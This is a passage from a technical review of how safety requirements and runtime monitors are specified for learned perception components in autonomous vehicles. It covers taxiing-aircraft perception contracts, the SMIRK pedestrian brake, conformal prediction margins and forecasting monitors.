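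Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to states outside the predicted sets. On test data, the sets contained the actual state 91.2% of the time. Nearly 9% of states fell outside, so some successful runs probably included such moments too. Leaving the set therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a failure. The 73% isn't an estimate for ordinary driving, because the team deliberately chose five kinds of extreme weather.

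### Computing the weakest condition

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a condition on the taxiing network without using the network or any images. Their software starts from a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement in coarse steps. In this model, the network may output any estimate. The software first confirms that the aircraft stays within 8 m and 35° when every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. It then works backward from the states that break a limit. If an estimate leads from a state to a violation, the software forbids that estimate in that state. If no choice of estimates can prevent a violation from some state, it counts that state as a violation too and continues backward.

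The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, which contains every sequence that keeps the aircraft safe. In this model, a network is safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. In the sign example, a network could meet the limit on per-image miss rate and still be unsafe, or exceed the limit and still be safe.

With three steps each for position and heading, the network has nine possible outputs. The number of allowed outputs depends on where the aircraft is. The table covers the middle (within 2.7 m of the line) and the right side, and the allowed outputs on the left mirror those on the right. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates the paper lists for one version of the network, assuming, as the paper's model does, that errors in position and heading are independent.

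| Actual position and heading | Safe steering commands | Allowed estimates | Estimate exactly right | Estimate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | any | 9 of 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Middle, pointing right | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 50% | 90% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 6 of 9 | 41% | 88% |
| Right, pointing right | left | 3 of 9 | 31% | 74% |

When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, the network may output anything, because no single command can take the aircraft past a limit from there. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right, the controller has to steer left. Three estimates make it do so: the correct one, one that is a step off in position only, and one that is a step off in heading only. If both are a step off, the aircraft goes straight on and leaves the taxiway.

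Some large errors are harmless. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight, the estimate "on the left, pointing right" is at least 5.4 m off in position, yet the contract allows it because the controller responds by going straight. A test that accepts only exact matches would reject this estimate and also penalize the 35% of wrong estimates in the middle, which can't cause a violation in the next step.

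The last column shows the opposite problem. This network is most accurate in the middle, where accuracy matters least. In the most dangerous state on the right, about one estimate in four is forbidden, compared with only 3% on the left. A developer with a limited budget for new training images would do well to spend it on cases where the aircraft is on the right and pointing outward. An average over all images wouldn't reveal this. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

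The software can also express the assumption in terms of the estimates alone, so that a monitor can check it during operation. Because the aircraft starts from a known state and its movement in the model is completely predictable, this monitor in effect calculates the position from the steering commands given so far. It stops the aircraft when the next estimate would lead to a violation. The monitor's guarantee depends on the movement model, and a gust of wind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft away from the calculated position. In the team's analysis, the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer, although more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

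Finer steps are practical. With 101 steps for position instead of three, the monitor has 301 states, and an ordinary laptop computed it in 82 seconds. The heading still had only three steps, so it is less clear how much computation refining both would take.

### What the methods need and guarantee

| | Risk budget | Perception contract | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to derive it | accepted failure probability, confirmation rule | labelled data, models of controller and vehicle | models of controller and vehicle in coarse steps |
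| Requirement on the network | miss rate per image | set of allowed estimates for each state | allowed sequences of estimates |
| Guarantee | budget met if misses are independent | safe if every estimate is allowed | safe if, and only if, every sequence is allowed |
| Where it can fail | errors that persist across images | estimates outside the set, conditions not sampled | differences between model and aircraft |

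Contracts and weakest assumptions both replace a single accuracy figure with a tolerance that depends on the state. Li and colleagues point out that the weakest assumption does not depend on the actual perception component. It therefore remains valid after retraining, but it may require performance that no available network can achieve. A contract fitted to data describes what a particular network does, so a developer has to check it again whenever the network changes.

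Neither gives a probability of failure, but a risk budget is a probability. To connect them, a tester can count the runs that contain a forbidden estimate. For the taxiing aircraft, if no more than one run in a million contains one, the probability of a violation is at most 10⁻⁶ per run, with no assumption about how errors within a run are related. The tester has to count runs rather than images, under test conditions that resemble service, including inputs that nobody can define in advance. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of the perception errors from sample runs, derives a probability of safety from the model, and then checks that probability against data from the setting in which the system will operate.

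## What resists specification in a learned component, and what is used instead

The requirements in the previous section compare a network's output with the right answer, which a simulator or a person supplies for each test image. Nobody can write down how to get from the image to that answer. The line along the middle of a taxiway is yellow, continuous and brighter than the pavement, but it is still the centerline when wet, worn, half in shadow or streaked with tyre rubber. A formula over pixel values that accepts all of these will probably accept some sealed cracks too. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) points out that engineers use machine learning for such tasks because they can't specify them clearly, which makes it difficult to require a specification afterwards.

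Looking inside the network doesn't help. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that a network has an astronomical number of possible internal states, with no known direct connection between those states and the result. They write requirements about objects instead:

for every object y: (pedestrian(y) and distance(y) ≤ X) → detected(y)

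Here pedestrian(y) means that y is in fact a pedestrian, and detected(y) means that the network reports one within a small distance ε of y's actual position. An engineer can test this formula, but it leaves "pedestrian" undefined, so whoever labels the test images decides whether the word covers someone on a scooter or a child in a pushchair.

One requirement says that the network should still detect the same pedestrian after small changes to the image. The printed formula doesn't express this, because it holds for any image in which the network also detects something other than a pedestrian, such as a parked car.

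### Inputs and training data

A specification of ordinary software can cover every input, if only by dividing the inputs into ranges. But even the 8 by 16 pixel images of the small taxiing network allow about 10³⁰⁸ different inputs if each pixel has 256 grey levels. Listing conditions instead of images still leaves many cases, because n yes-or-no features, such as rain or low sun, have 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Some conditions are also unknown in advance, which is why *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls such surroundings an open context. The paper cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the height and angle of the truck. Each of these is unremarkable by itself, and a list of single conditions would not have included the combination.

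Training data takes the place of the missing specification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification". But nobody wrote the data as a specification, so it contains decisions that nobody noticed making. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. One written requirement is that the system identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. The training images show eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, and among those eight every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. A reader would assume that the requirement covers girls, but the training images include none.

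Rueß and Burton note that a trained network can give wrong answers even for its own training examples, so the training data aren't binding in the way a specification is.

### What an average hides

For a network that classifies images, Bensalem and colleagues define the error rate in operation, in the 2023 paper, as

error rate = Σ O(x) · e(x)

where O(x) is the probability that image x occurs and e(x) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula weights each error by how common the image is and ignores how dangerous the error would be.

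If 2% of pedestrians are children, and a network misses all of them and 1% of the adults, its overall miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, which looks low. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated car that used a standard detection network trained on a general collection of photographs. In a test that varied only the size of the pedestrian, the network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable.

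A separate limit for children solves only this case, because the engineer has to know which groups to separate before setting limits for them.

### Networks that steer or brake directly

A network that steers directly from the camera image, like the one in the car that Sharifi and colleagues tested, is an end-to-end policy. It doesn't estimate cross-track error (cte), so an engineer can't require that estimate to be within half a metre of the true value or write a perception contract for it.

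Two kinds of requirement still work. The first is the safety metric f, which applies unchanged. The second is a list of the safe commands for each actual state. Păsăreanu and colleagues used such a list for the taxiing aircraft to work out which estimates to allow, but it can also apply to a network that outputs the command itself. To check this second requirement, an engineer needs ground truth and a model of how the vehicle moves.

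If developers train the policy by reward, they also have to build the safety requirement into the reward. In their 2023 list of engineering challenges, Bensalem and colleagues contrast this with object detection, where specifying a limit on the error rate is relatively straightforward.

The missing estimate also makes failures harder to explain. Fremont and colleagues showed that the taxiing network was at fault by replacing its estimate with the true value, which a tester can't do with an end-to-end policy. Errors also take longer to detect. A tester can see at once that a detector has missed a pedestrian 70 m ahead. If an end-to-end policy doesn't brake for the same image, it may have missed the pedestrian, or it may be right not to brake yet, since a car at 70 km/h needs only about 24 m to stop when it brakes at 8 m/s². The tester can't tell which until the car is much closer.

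### What engineers report

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 automotive practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts and grouped the results into themes. In the paper, "requirements debt" means requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that someone will have to repair later at a higher cost.

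Saeeda and Abraham's main finding is that the written requirements fall behind the network, which they call semantic drift. Developers retrain the network or add a capability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the requirements still describe the old version. A new camera or lidar with a different range or resolution has a similar effect, because the software that combines the sensors' data needs recalibrating and the change may not be recorded in every test document. The rules also change, and one engineering manager said that tests that used to be the same across Europe are now being fine-tuned country by country.

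A machine-learning engineer said the main requirement for a new version is that any regression must be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. That is probably a realistic rule for a network that nobody can improve everywhere at once, but somebody has to decide what counts as more important. Under a rule based on average accuracy, a developer could trade worse detection of children for better detection of adults.

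Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to the difference in speed between retraining and requirements work, and only partly to negligence. Their suggestions include a register of the checks that each change has made necessary. The interviews are good evidence that engineers recognize the problem, but they don't show how large it is or whether it has caused failures. Some of the proposed mechanisms also have little support. For example, the claim that new computing hardware makes old verification evidence obsolete is supported only by a single remark that computing will move "into quantum in the future".

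### Performance under stated conditions

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems) is six-stage guidance for building a safety case for a learned component. Its second stage divides the component's safety requirements into performance requirements, which state what the component must achieve, and robustness requirements, which state the conditions under which it must keep achieving it. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, argue that one sentence should state both. Their example requires a network to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away, under all conditions in a numbered set.

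The sets start from 22 factors that can degrade a camera image, in five groups covering manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interaction with other parts of the car. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be absent, low or high. Combining the states within each group and removing contradictory combinations gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, and each row becomes a condition for the performance requirement.

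The five grids have 252 rows in total, which a test team could work through. But each grid combines factors only within its own group. A scratched lens is in the use group and low light is in the environment group, so no row contains both, although a scratch may matter most when oncoming headlights are the only light. Combining all five grids would give about 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical rows to future work.

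Another difficulty is that some states are defined by their effect on object detection. A lens scratch is "high" if it impairs detection, so requiring the network to detect pedestrians correctly in that state means requiring it to do well where, by definition, it does badly. For such rows, it is more sensible to require something of the whole system, such as recognizing the scratch and slowing down.

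The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so its value is mostly in the form it gives the requirement. A tester can't refute "The network shall detect pedestrians" until someone adds the distance, the conditions and an error rate, and the grid supplies only the conditions.

### The requirement list of a pedestrian brake

SMIRK has a complete list with numbers, which makes it useful to examine. The requirement for the whole system is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "If" rules out missed pedestrians, and "only if" rules out braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A radar reports objects, and the network has to identify pedestrians among those that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds. For these objects, the component has to meet the following limits:

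| Quantity | Limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
| Sequences of five images with at most one miss | at least 99% | within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | within 80 m |
| Processing speed | at least 10 images per second | any |

The 80 m limit fits SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, at which a car covers 78 m in 4 seconds. But if the pedestrian runs toward the car at 15 km/h, the 4 seconds begin at 94 m, where the general requirement to identify pedestrians applies but none of the accuracy limits do.

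The 93% figure has a less convincing origin. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* takes it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and reports that a feasibility study and later system tests confirmed it. Those tests can show that 93% is achievable and that the simulated car performs well with it, but not why 93% is enough. Pai at least tries to justify the figure for the road-sign detector by calculating it from a risk budget.

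The limits also differ in strictness. If the miss rate is 7% and misses are independent, then in about 96% of five-image sequences the network would miss a pedestrian at most once. Raising that share to 99% requires a miss rate of about 3.3%. If misses always last for the whole sequence, the rate has to be 1% or less. The requirement on sequences is therefore probably the one that matters, and it is the closest to what braking requires.

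At ten images per second, a network exactly at the limit of 0.1% per image has up to a 1% chance of a false identification in each second that the car is on course for a traffic cone. In SMIRK's design, a single false identification can trigger ghost braking. In its hazard analysis, the SMIRK team rated ghost braking as almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

The data are part of the requirement here too. Each of the eight figures appears in 616 simulated scenes, so the child accounts for an eighth of the scenes. If the test images have the same mix, a network that misses every child has a miss rate of at least 12.5% and fails the 7% limit. A network that misses only the child, in half of the images that show it, has a miss rate of about 6% and passes. Balancing the scenes makes the limit protect children much better than it would if they made up 2% of the data, but the number 7%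 doesn't show this.

All of this holds for a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks upright in a straight line. The team chose these narrow conditions so that it could complete a safety case.

### If a person can see it

Hu and colleagues base the conditions on human performance instead of choosing them by hand. Their principle is that an image change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the component's either. To turn this into a requirement, they need a measure of how much an image has changed and the point at which people start to do worse.

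Visual change is measured as 1 − VIF, where VIF is an existing index of visual quality that compares a changed image with the original. A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and values near 1 mean a severe loss. The value is also set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. The measure puts frost, blur and noise on one scale, whatever settings produced them.

The limit on how much an image may change comes from an experiment in which about 2,000 people online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether there was a car. The experiment used eight kinds of change and collected five answers per image. People's accuracy dropped significantly once the visual change from frost exceeded 0.84. Up to that point, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. A second requirement is only that the network give the same answer as before the change,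 with a limit of 0.91 for frost. Checking this doesn't require correct labels, which is convenient for large collections of road images.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the six trained on full-sized photographs lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. Among these, the widely used ResNet50 lost 0.45 points under random noise. To pass at 95% confidence, it would have had to be about one point more accurate on the noisy images than on the clean ones. Larger test batches would reduce that margin. Some networks trained on very small images did much worse, and one lost eight points when the contrast changed.

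The requirement's main weakness is that it is relative. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network meets the requirement on accuracy by getting one in three original images and one in three changed images right. The requirement can therefore only supplement an absolute limit such as SMIRK's. The threshold also depends on the images. For frost on the very small images it was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a team working on taxiing would need new experiments, preferably with pilots judging the distance from the centerline.

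Such experiments would be useful. The aircraft's own shadow made the taxiing network fail in the afternoon, but it doesn't confuse a pilot, so a human-based requirement that included shadows would have exposed the fault without anyone having to decide how much shadow is acceptable. The requirement doesn't cover changes that people can't handle either, such as dense fog, and the vehicle still has to do something safe in those conditions.

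### Requirements from failures

Bennaceur and colleagues accept that the first version of the requirements will be wrong and organize the work around correcting it. Their framework, REAL, uses a relation from traditional requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

A system that behaves as described in S meets the requirements R if its surroundings match the assumptions D. A search program varies the simulated surroundings until the system breaks a requirement. Engineers then look for the condition, called an obstacle, that causes a group of failures, and change the system, the requirement or the assumptions.

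In their example, the car has to brake for pedestrians. The obstacles they found were small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. They tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances continued |
| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
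| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | almost no effect |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

They attribute the larger network's late braking to its longer computing time, 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. At 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so this can hardly be the reason. There were also few runs. The 8% collision rate is 2 collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

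The last repair is the most interesting for requirements because it leaves the network unchanged. The car now slows for a detection with 30% confidence, which used to count as a miss, so a weaker network is good enough. This will probably cause more unnecessary braking, which had already increased when the team adjusted the network's thresholds.

Finally, they revised the requirement itself, adding explicit limits on visibility, computing time and confidence, and weaker guarantees when the network is uncertain. This is justified if the original requirement was too ambitious, but it is also an easy way to hide failures. A team that adds "except in fog" to its assumptions restores the relation D, S ⊨ R without making anyone safer, unless something keeps the car off the road in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by separating failures under admissible conditions from those outside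 them, and they count 50% fog as admissible. But no drivers, pedestrians or regulators took part in the study, so the researchers made that judgement themselves. They also didn't compare REAL with ordinary testing and fixing, and most teams would have tried retraining on images of children anyway.

### Does the component need its own specification?

One position is that a learned component doesn't need its own specification, because a requirement on the vehicle, a run-time monitor and a trusted fallback are enough. As Rueß and Burton present the argument, engineers can build the monitor and the switch to the fallback with established methods, which takes the learned component off the safety-critical path. But they think this arrangement suits only a small class of systems with limited autonomy.

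Some researchers prefer to derive a condition on the perception component by working backward from the safe states of the whole system, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for taxiing. Bensalem and colleagues, in their paper on provable guarantees, also want to analyse both levels, the system first and then the component, since analysing the component alone can overlook risks from its interaction with the rest of the system.

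Certification rules favour a component specification too. Rueß and Burton observe that current rules require complete and correct specifications before operation, and conclude that those rules don't fit systems of this kind. The European guidance that He and Schumann followed is less demanding and calls for performance and reliability metrics. SMIRK's list would count as a specification by that standard, although it doesn't define a pedestrian. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how complete a specification has to be.

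For the rest, the answer depends on the vehicle. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop where it is, so a monitor with its own source of position could protect it from the errors of a poorly understood network. A pedestrian brake has no similar fallback, because a monitor that uses the same camera may miss the same pedestrian, and one that brakes whenever it is in doubt causes the ghost braking that the requirement forbids. The safety argument for the brake therefore has to rely partly on limits on the network's errors. Even for the aircraft, an airline would want to know how often the monitor will stop it on the way to the runway, and limiting those stops also places a requirement on the network.

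## Computing the metric when the true state is unknown

A monitor that is supposed to stop the aircraft before it reaches the limit has to compute f without knowing the actual cte. The most convenient substitute is the network's own estimate, but then the monitor's result contains the same errors it is supposed to catch. In the earlier example, the aircraft taxies 5.4 m to the left of the line while its network estimates zero, so the monitor would give no warning.

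The estimation errors can be about as large as the limits. The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed had a mean absolute error of 1.185 m in cte and 7.86° in heading. Boeing's cte limit for the same task is 1.5 m, and Sharifi and colleagues use a heading limit of 5°. Many individual errors are well above the average. If the errors in cte were normally distributed around zero, 1% of them would exceed 3.8 m. A monitor that allowed for errors of that size could never confirm that cte was within the 1.5 m limit, even when the estimate was exactly zero.

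### A second source of position

Satellite positioning doesn't depend on light, shadows or painted markings, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the network. Sharifi and colleagues assume that a satellite receiver can measure the actual cte in service. They don't consider this assumption restrictive, because engineers should define safety requirements in measurable terms anyway. But a quantity that a tester can read from a simulator may be hard to measure to within a metre on board.

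A receiver measures the position of its antenna, with some error. To compute a wheel's cte from that position, the monitor also needs the aircraft's heading and an accurate map of the centerline. Suppose the errors from all these sources total at most 2 m. The receiver is then too inaccurate to check a 1.5 m tracking limit, but it can still be used to check the harm limit. If a wheel leaves the pavement at a cte of 6.5 m, the monitor can rule that out whenever the computed cte is 4.5 m or less.

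Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. It adds up measured acceleration and rotation from a known starting point, so its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in sideways acceleration produces a position error of ½ · 0.01 · t², which is 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 162 m after a three-minute taxi run. Inertial navigation can therefore bridge a short loss of the satellite signal, but it can't replace the signal.

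When two sources disagree, the monitor still can't determine which is wrong. If the camera gives 0 m and the receiver gives 5.4 m, the cautious choice is to compute f from the larger distance. That catches the biased network, but it also stops the aircraft whenever the receiver wrongly reports a large distance.

### Adding an error margin

If an engineer knows how large the error of an estimate can be, the monitor can add that amount before comparing with the limit:

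f = |estimated cte| + m − 5

where m is the error margin. In this constructed example, the estimate is 4.2 m, and 99% of the estimates are within 1.0 m of the actual value. Without the margin, f = −0.8 and the aircraft seems to meet the requirement comfortably. With it, f = 4.2 + 1.0 − 5 = +0.2. The aircraft may well be within the limit, since an actual cte anywhere from 3.2 to 5.2 m is compatible with the estimate, but the monitor can't show that it is.

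A positive value now means that safety has not been shown, rather than that a violation has occurred. In practice, the aircraft gets a 4 m limit on its estimated position, which leaves a 1 m margin for measurement error. The error exceeds this margin in 1% of estimates. At one estimate per second, that is almost two per three-minute run on average, although such an error matters only if it hides a position near or beyond the limit.

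### How conformal prediction sets the margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing m from data, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. For a 99% margin, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 images with known positions that the developers did not use for training.
2. Run the network on each and record the absolute error in cte.
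3. Sort the errors and use the 990th smallest as m.

If nothing distinguishes a new image from the 999 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th smallest recorded error only if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000, which has a probability of 1%. In general, with n recorded images and an accepted failure probability α, the margin is the recorded error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

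The formula also gives the minimum number of images needed, which is 99 for a 99% margin and 999,999 for a margin that fails once in a million estimates.

Statisticians call the condition on the new image exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases does not change their joint probability. This condition is weaker than independence, but images from a new airport or the first snow of the winter would still violate it. The 99% is an average, like the sign detector's miss rate, so if images taken in low sun are rare, the margin can be too small for all of them.

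*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to landing by camera. The network draws a box around the runway, and conformal prediction enlarges the box so that it contains the real runway at a risk level the user chooses. In landing, each image shows a new position on the approach. In taxiing, as in any closed loop, a further complication is that the margin changes what the aircraft does and therefore which images come next.

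### A conformal shield for taxiing

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried the method in a closed loop, with a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft. They divided the robot's positions and headings into 15 states. For each camera image, the conformal step turns the network's output into a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability.

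A shield then allows a command ("left", "right" or "straight") only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. A command is acceptable in a state if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps stays below a threshold, assuming the best possible steering and perfect perception afterwards. Sometimes no command qualifies. For example, if the set contains both "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", the robot needs to steer right in the first state and left in the second. Scarbro and colleagues call the robot "stuck" when no command qualifies.

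They computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the conformal shield with one that relies on the single most likely state and so always leaves at least one command. The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures. With sets that should contain the actual state 95% of the time, the robot rarely got stuck and could finish more often than with the comparison shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it finished less often. Failures fell at those levels partly because some runs ended early, since a robot that has stopped can't leave the taxiway.

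The result supports a moderate confidence level for this robot but is not a guarantee. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot chooses its own path and spends more time in some states than in others. The images it sees in operation are therefore not exchangeable with those used to size the sets. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new images with the shielded robot, recomputing the sets and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would work.

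They prove a bound for a robot that always perceives its state correctly and never gets stuck. If each command may carry a risk of at most λ, the probability of a failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound for 30 steps is 96%. A useful guarantee would require a far smaller λ, which would leave the robot stuck more often.

### Forecasting the metric

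A margin covers the present moment, but a person or a fallback needs time to react. Sharifi and colleagues therefore forecast f for the next three seconds, their figure for the minimum human reaction time. Their forecaster receives three kinds of input:

- the network's recent outputs
- the operating context, which for the aircraft means the time of day, the cloud cover, and the cte and heading at the start
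- the recent values of f itself

If the highest forecast value over the three seconds is zero or more, the monitor predicts a violation.

The forecast is a probability distribution, so someone has to choose which value to act on. Sharifi and colleagues recommend the upper tail. Suppose the median forecast is −0.8 and the 99.5% quantile, the value that f should stay below with a probability of 99.5%, is +0.3. A monitor that uses the quantile gives a warning, while one that uses the median does not. More of the quantile monitor's warnings will be false, but delaying a flight is less serious than missing a violation that could cause an accident.

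They generated 1,996 simulated taxi runs of about 200 seconds each, with the conditions spread evenly over their ranges, and compared four forecasting models. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next. It takes only the operating context and past values of f, not the network's outputs. Seq2Seq and MQCNN, which use convolutional networks, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) produce the whole forecast at once. The table shows results for the aircraft's 5 m requirement, averaged over 30 trainings, when the monitor acts on the 99.5% quantile. The test data contained about 49,000 cases with an actual violation.

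| Model | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 1,670 | 1,643 |
| MQCNN | 1,038 | 2,225 |
| TFT | 17 | 4,026 |
| DeepAR | 10 | 19,859 |

TFT is the best compromise, but it still raises two false alarms per run. Several false alarms can belong to one episode because the monitor makes a new forecast every second.

The other two requirements were harder. For TFT, the effect of acting on the tail was:

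| Requirement | Violations predicted: median | Violations predicted: tail | Correct warnings: median | Correct warnings: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5 m | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft, 5° | 61.8% | 93.2% | 80.4% | 30.8% |
| Car, 5 m | 62.7% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 60.5% |

With the median, the monitor would miss more than a third of the heading violations and of the car's violations, which is a good reason to use the tail. But with the tail, more than two thirds of the heading warnings are false. The team's combined score, which weights missed violations more heavily than false alarms, was slightly better for heading with the 97.5% quantile than with the 99.5% quantile. The car results come from a small data set of 175 recordings averaging 17.5 seconds.

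Computing time is not an obstacle. TFT needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast, though on a data-centre graphics processor rather than an onboard computer. DeepAR took 10 milliseconds or more to forecast 12 seconds ahead, which Sharifi and colleagues consider too slow for many control systems. That delay would hardly matter for an aircraft whose data arrive once per second. The loss of accuracy matters more, because no model forecasting 12 seconds ahead did as well overall as TFT did at three seconds.

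The near-perfect figure for the 5 m requirement needs some caution. The team trained the forecasters on the earlier part of the runs and tested them on the later part. By then, many aircraft had settled on a line more than 5 m from the centerline. A rule that always predicts the current value of f would also forecast most of those violations, but the comparison doesn't include such a rule. The heading results are probably a better indication of how well the method forecasts a change.

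The third input is a larger problem. In the experiment, the past values of f came from the simulator's ground truth. In service, they would have to come from the satellite receiver that Sharifi and colleagues assume, with its errors. If they came from the network's estimates instead, the forecaster would receive a steady −5 for the aircraft on the wrong line. DeepAR found almost every violation of the 5 m requirement without any network output, so the past values evidently carry much of the information. The experiment therefore shows how to look three seconds ahead when f is known up to the present, but not how to find f. (The Bayesian model of Asaadi and colleagues does attempt the latter, inferring the actual cte from the images and estimates.)

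The forecaster is also a learned component, and it can fail in conditions missing from its training runs. All the simulated runs had constant weather. Its combined score was lowest on cloudy afternoons, and Sharifi and colleagues suggest treating this as a reason for more training runs or closer supervision. Its 99.5% is also the model's own figure, without the kind of guarantee that conformal prediction gives. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, a proof of concept from 2025, combines a prediction model with conformal prediction to warn test pilots in advance.

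### Rules for the signals on board

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes monitors that estimate how uncertain an output is from monitors that check whether outputs are consistent. Consistency checks need no estimate of the error, but someone who knows the application has to write them. The monitor He and Schumann built for the taxiing system consists largely of such checks. The R2U2 tool evaluates them on board once per second as temporal logic formulas.

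The signals include the network's two estimates and how fast they change, the wheel speed, the local time, the brightness and sharpness of the camera image, and any obstructions in it. None of them is ground truth. Satellite navigation supplies the position at the start of the run and the speed along the runway, but not the cte during the run. The table applies some of the rules to the aircraft that has settled 5.4 m to the left while its network estimates zero. In the table, □ covers a stretch of the recent past, and θ is a threshold that differs by rule.

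| Rule | Formula | Aircraft on the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Don't keep pointing outward near the left border | not □ (cte < −θ and he < 0), over 10 s | passes |
| The estimates must not jump | rates of change of cte and he below θ | passes |
| The estimates must not freeze | not □ (both rates are 0) | fails only if both estimates are exactly constant |
| Taxi only between 9:00 and 14:30 | 9:00 < time < 14:30 | depends on the time |

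The border rule uses the network's estimates of cross-track error (cte) and heading error (he), so a constant error in those estimates defeats it. It therefore doesn't constrain the aircraft's true position, although it looks like a safety requirement on the aircraft. The rule against frozen estimates might catch this fault by luck, but it would also stop an aircraft that was tracking the centerline perfectly. These rules are better suited to detecting erratic outputs, a dead camera or bad light than a steady bias.

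In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) describe an earlier version of the monitor and mention a possible remedy, a Kalman filter, which can compare a signal with a model of how the aircraft moves. If the aircraft starts on the centerline and steers left for a while, the model puts it left of the centerline, so an estimate of zero doesn't match the model. They didn't include the filter in their case study.

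They do show why a monitor shouldn't react to every bad value. The controller corrects short errors by itself, so one rule tolerates heading estimates beyond 10° for up to two seconds. Another should raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts for more than 10 seconds:

□ ((|he| > 10°) until[0,9] (|he| ≤ 8°))

As printed, this formula is too strict. A heading error of 9° satisfies neither half, so it sets off the alarm immediately, although it is smaller than the 10° that the rule is about. An aircraft whose heading error falls from 12° to 9° to 7° in two seconds also fails. The intended rule is probably "whenever |he| exceeds 10°, it must fall to 8° or less within 9 seconds":

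□ (|he| > 10° → ◇[0,9] |he| ≤ 8°)

Many thresholds come from simulation, and the limit behind them is loose. He and Schumann derive the permitted starting positions from runs in which cte stays below 40 feet (12.2 m), a wider limit than any the other teams used. The time window is also loose, since they report that performance drops after 2 pm but the rule allows until 2:30 pm.

### Switching to another network or a fallback

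The monitor doesn't have to stop the aircraft as soon as a rule fails. He and Schumann give it both of the networks they compared, and the rules select one by the estimated cte, since each is weaker on one side of the centerline. The choice also depends on dirt on the lens. One network is better overall but fails when a speck is in certain parts of the image, while the other is less sensitive to specks. A conventional program locates the dirt, and the monitor changes networks only if the speck is in a critical region. A rule that reacted to every speck would cause many needless stops.

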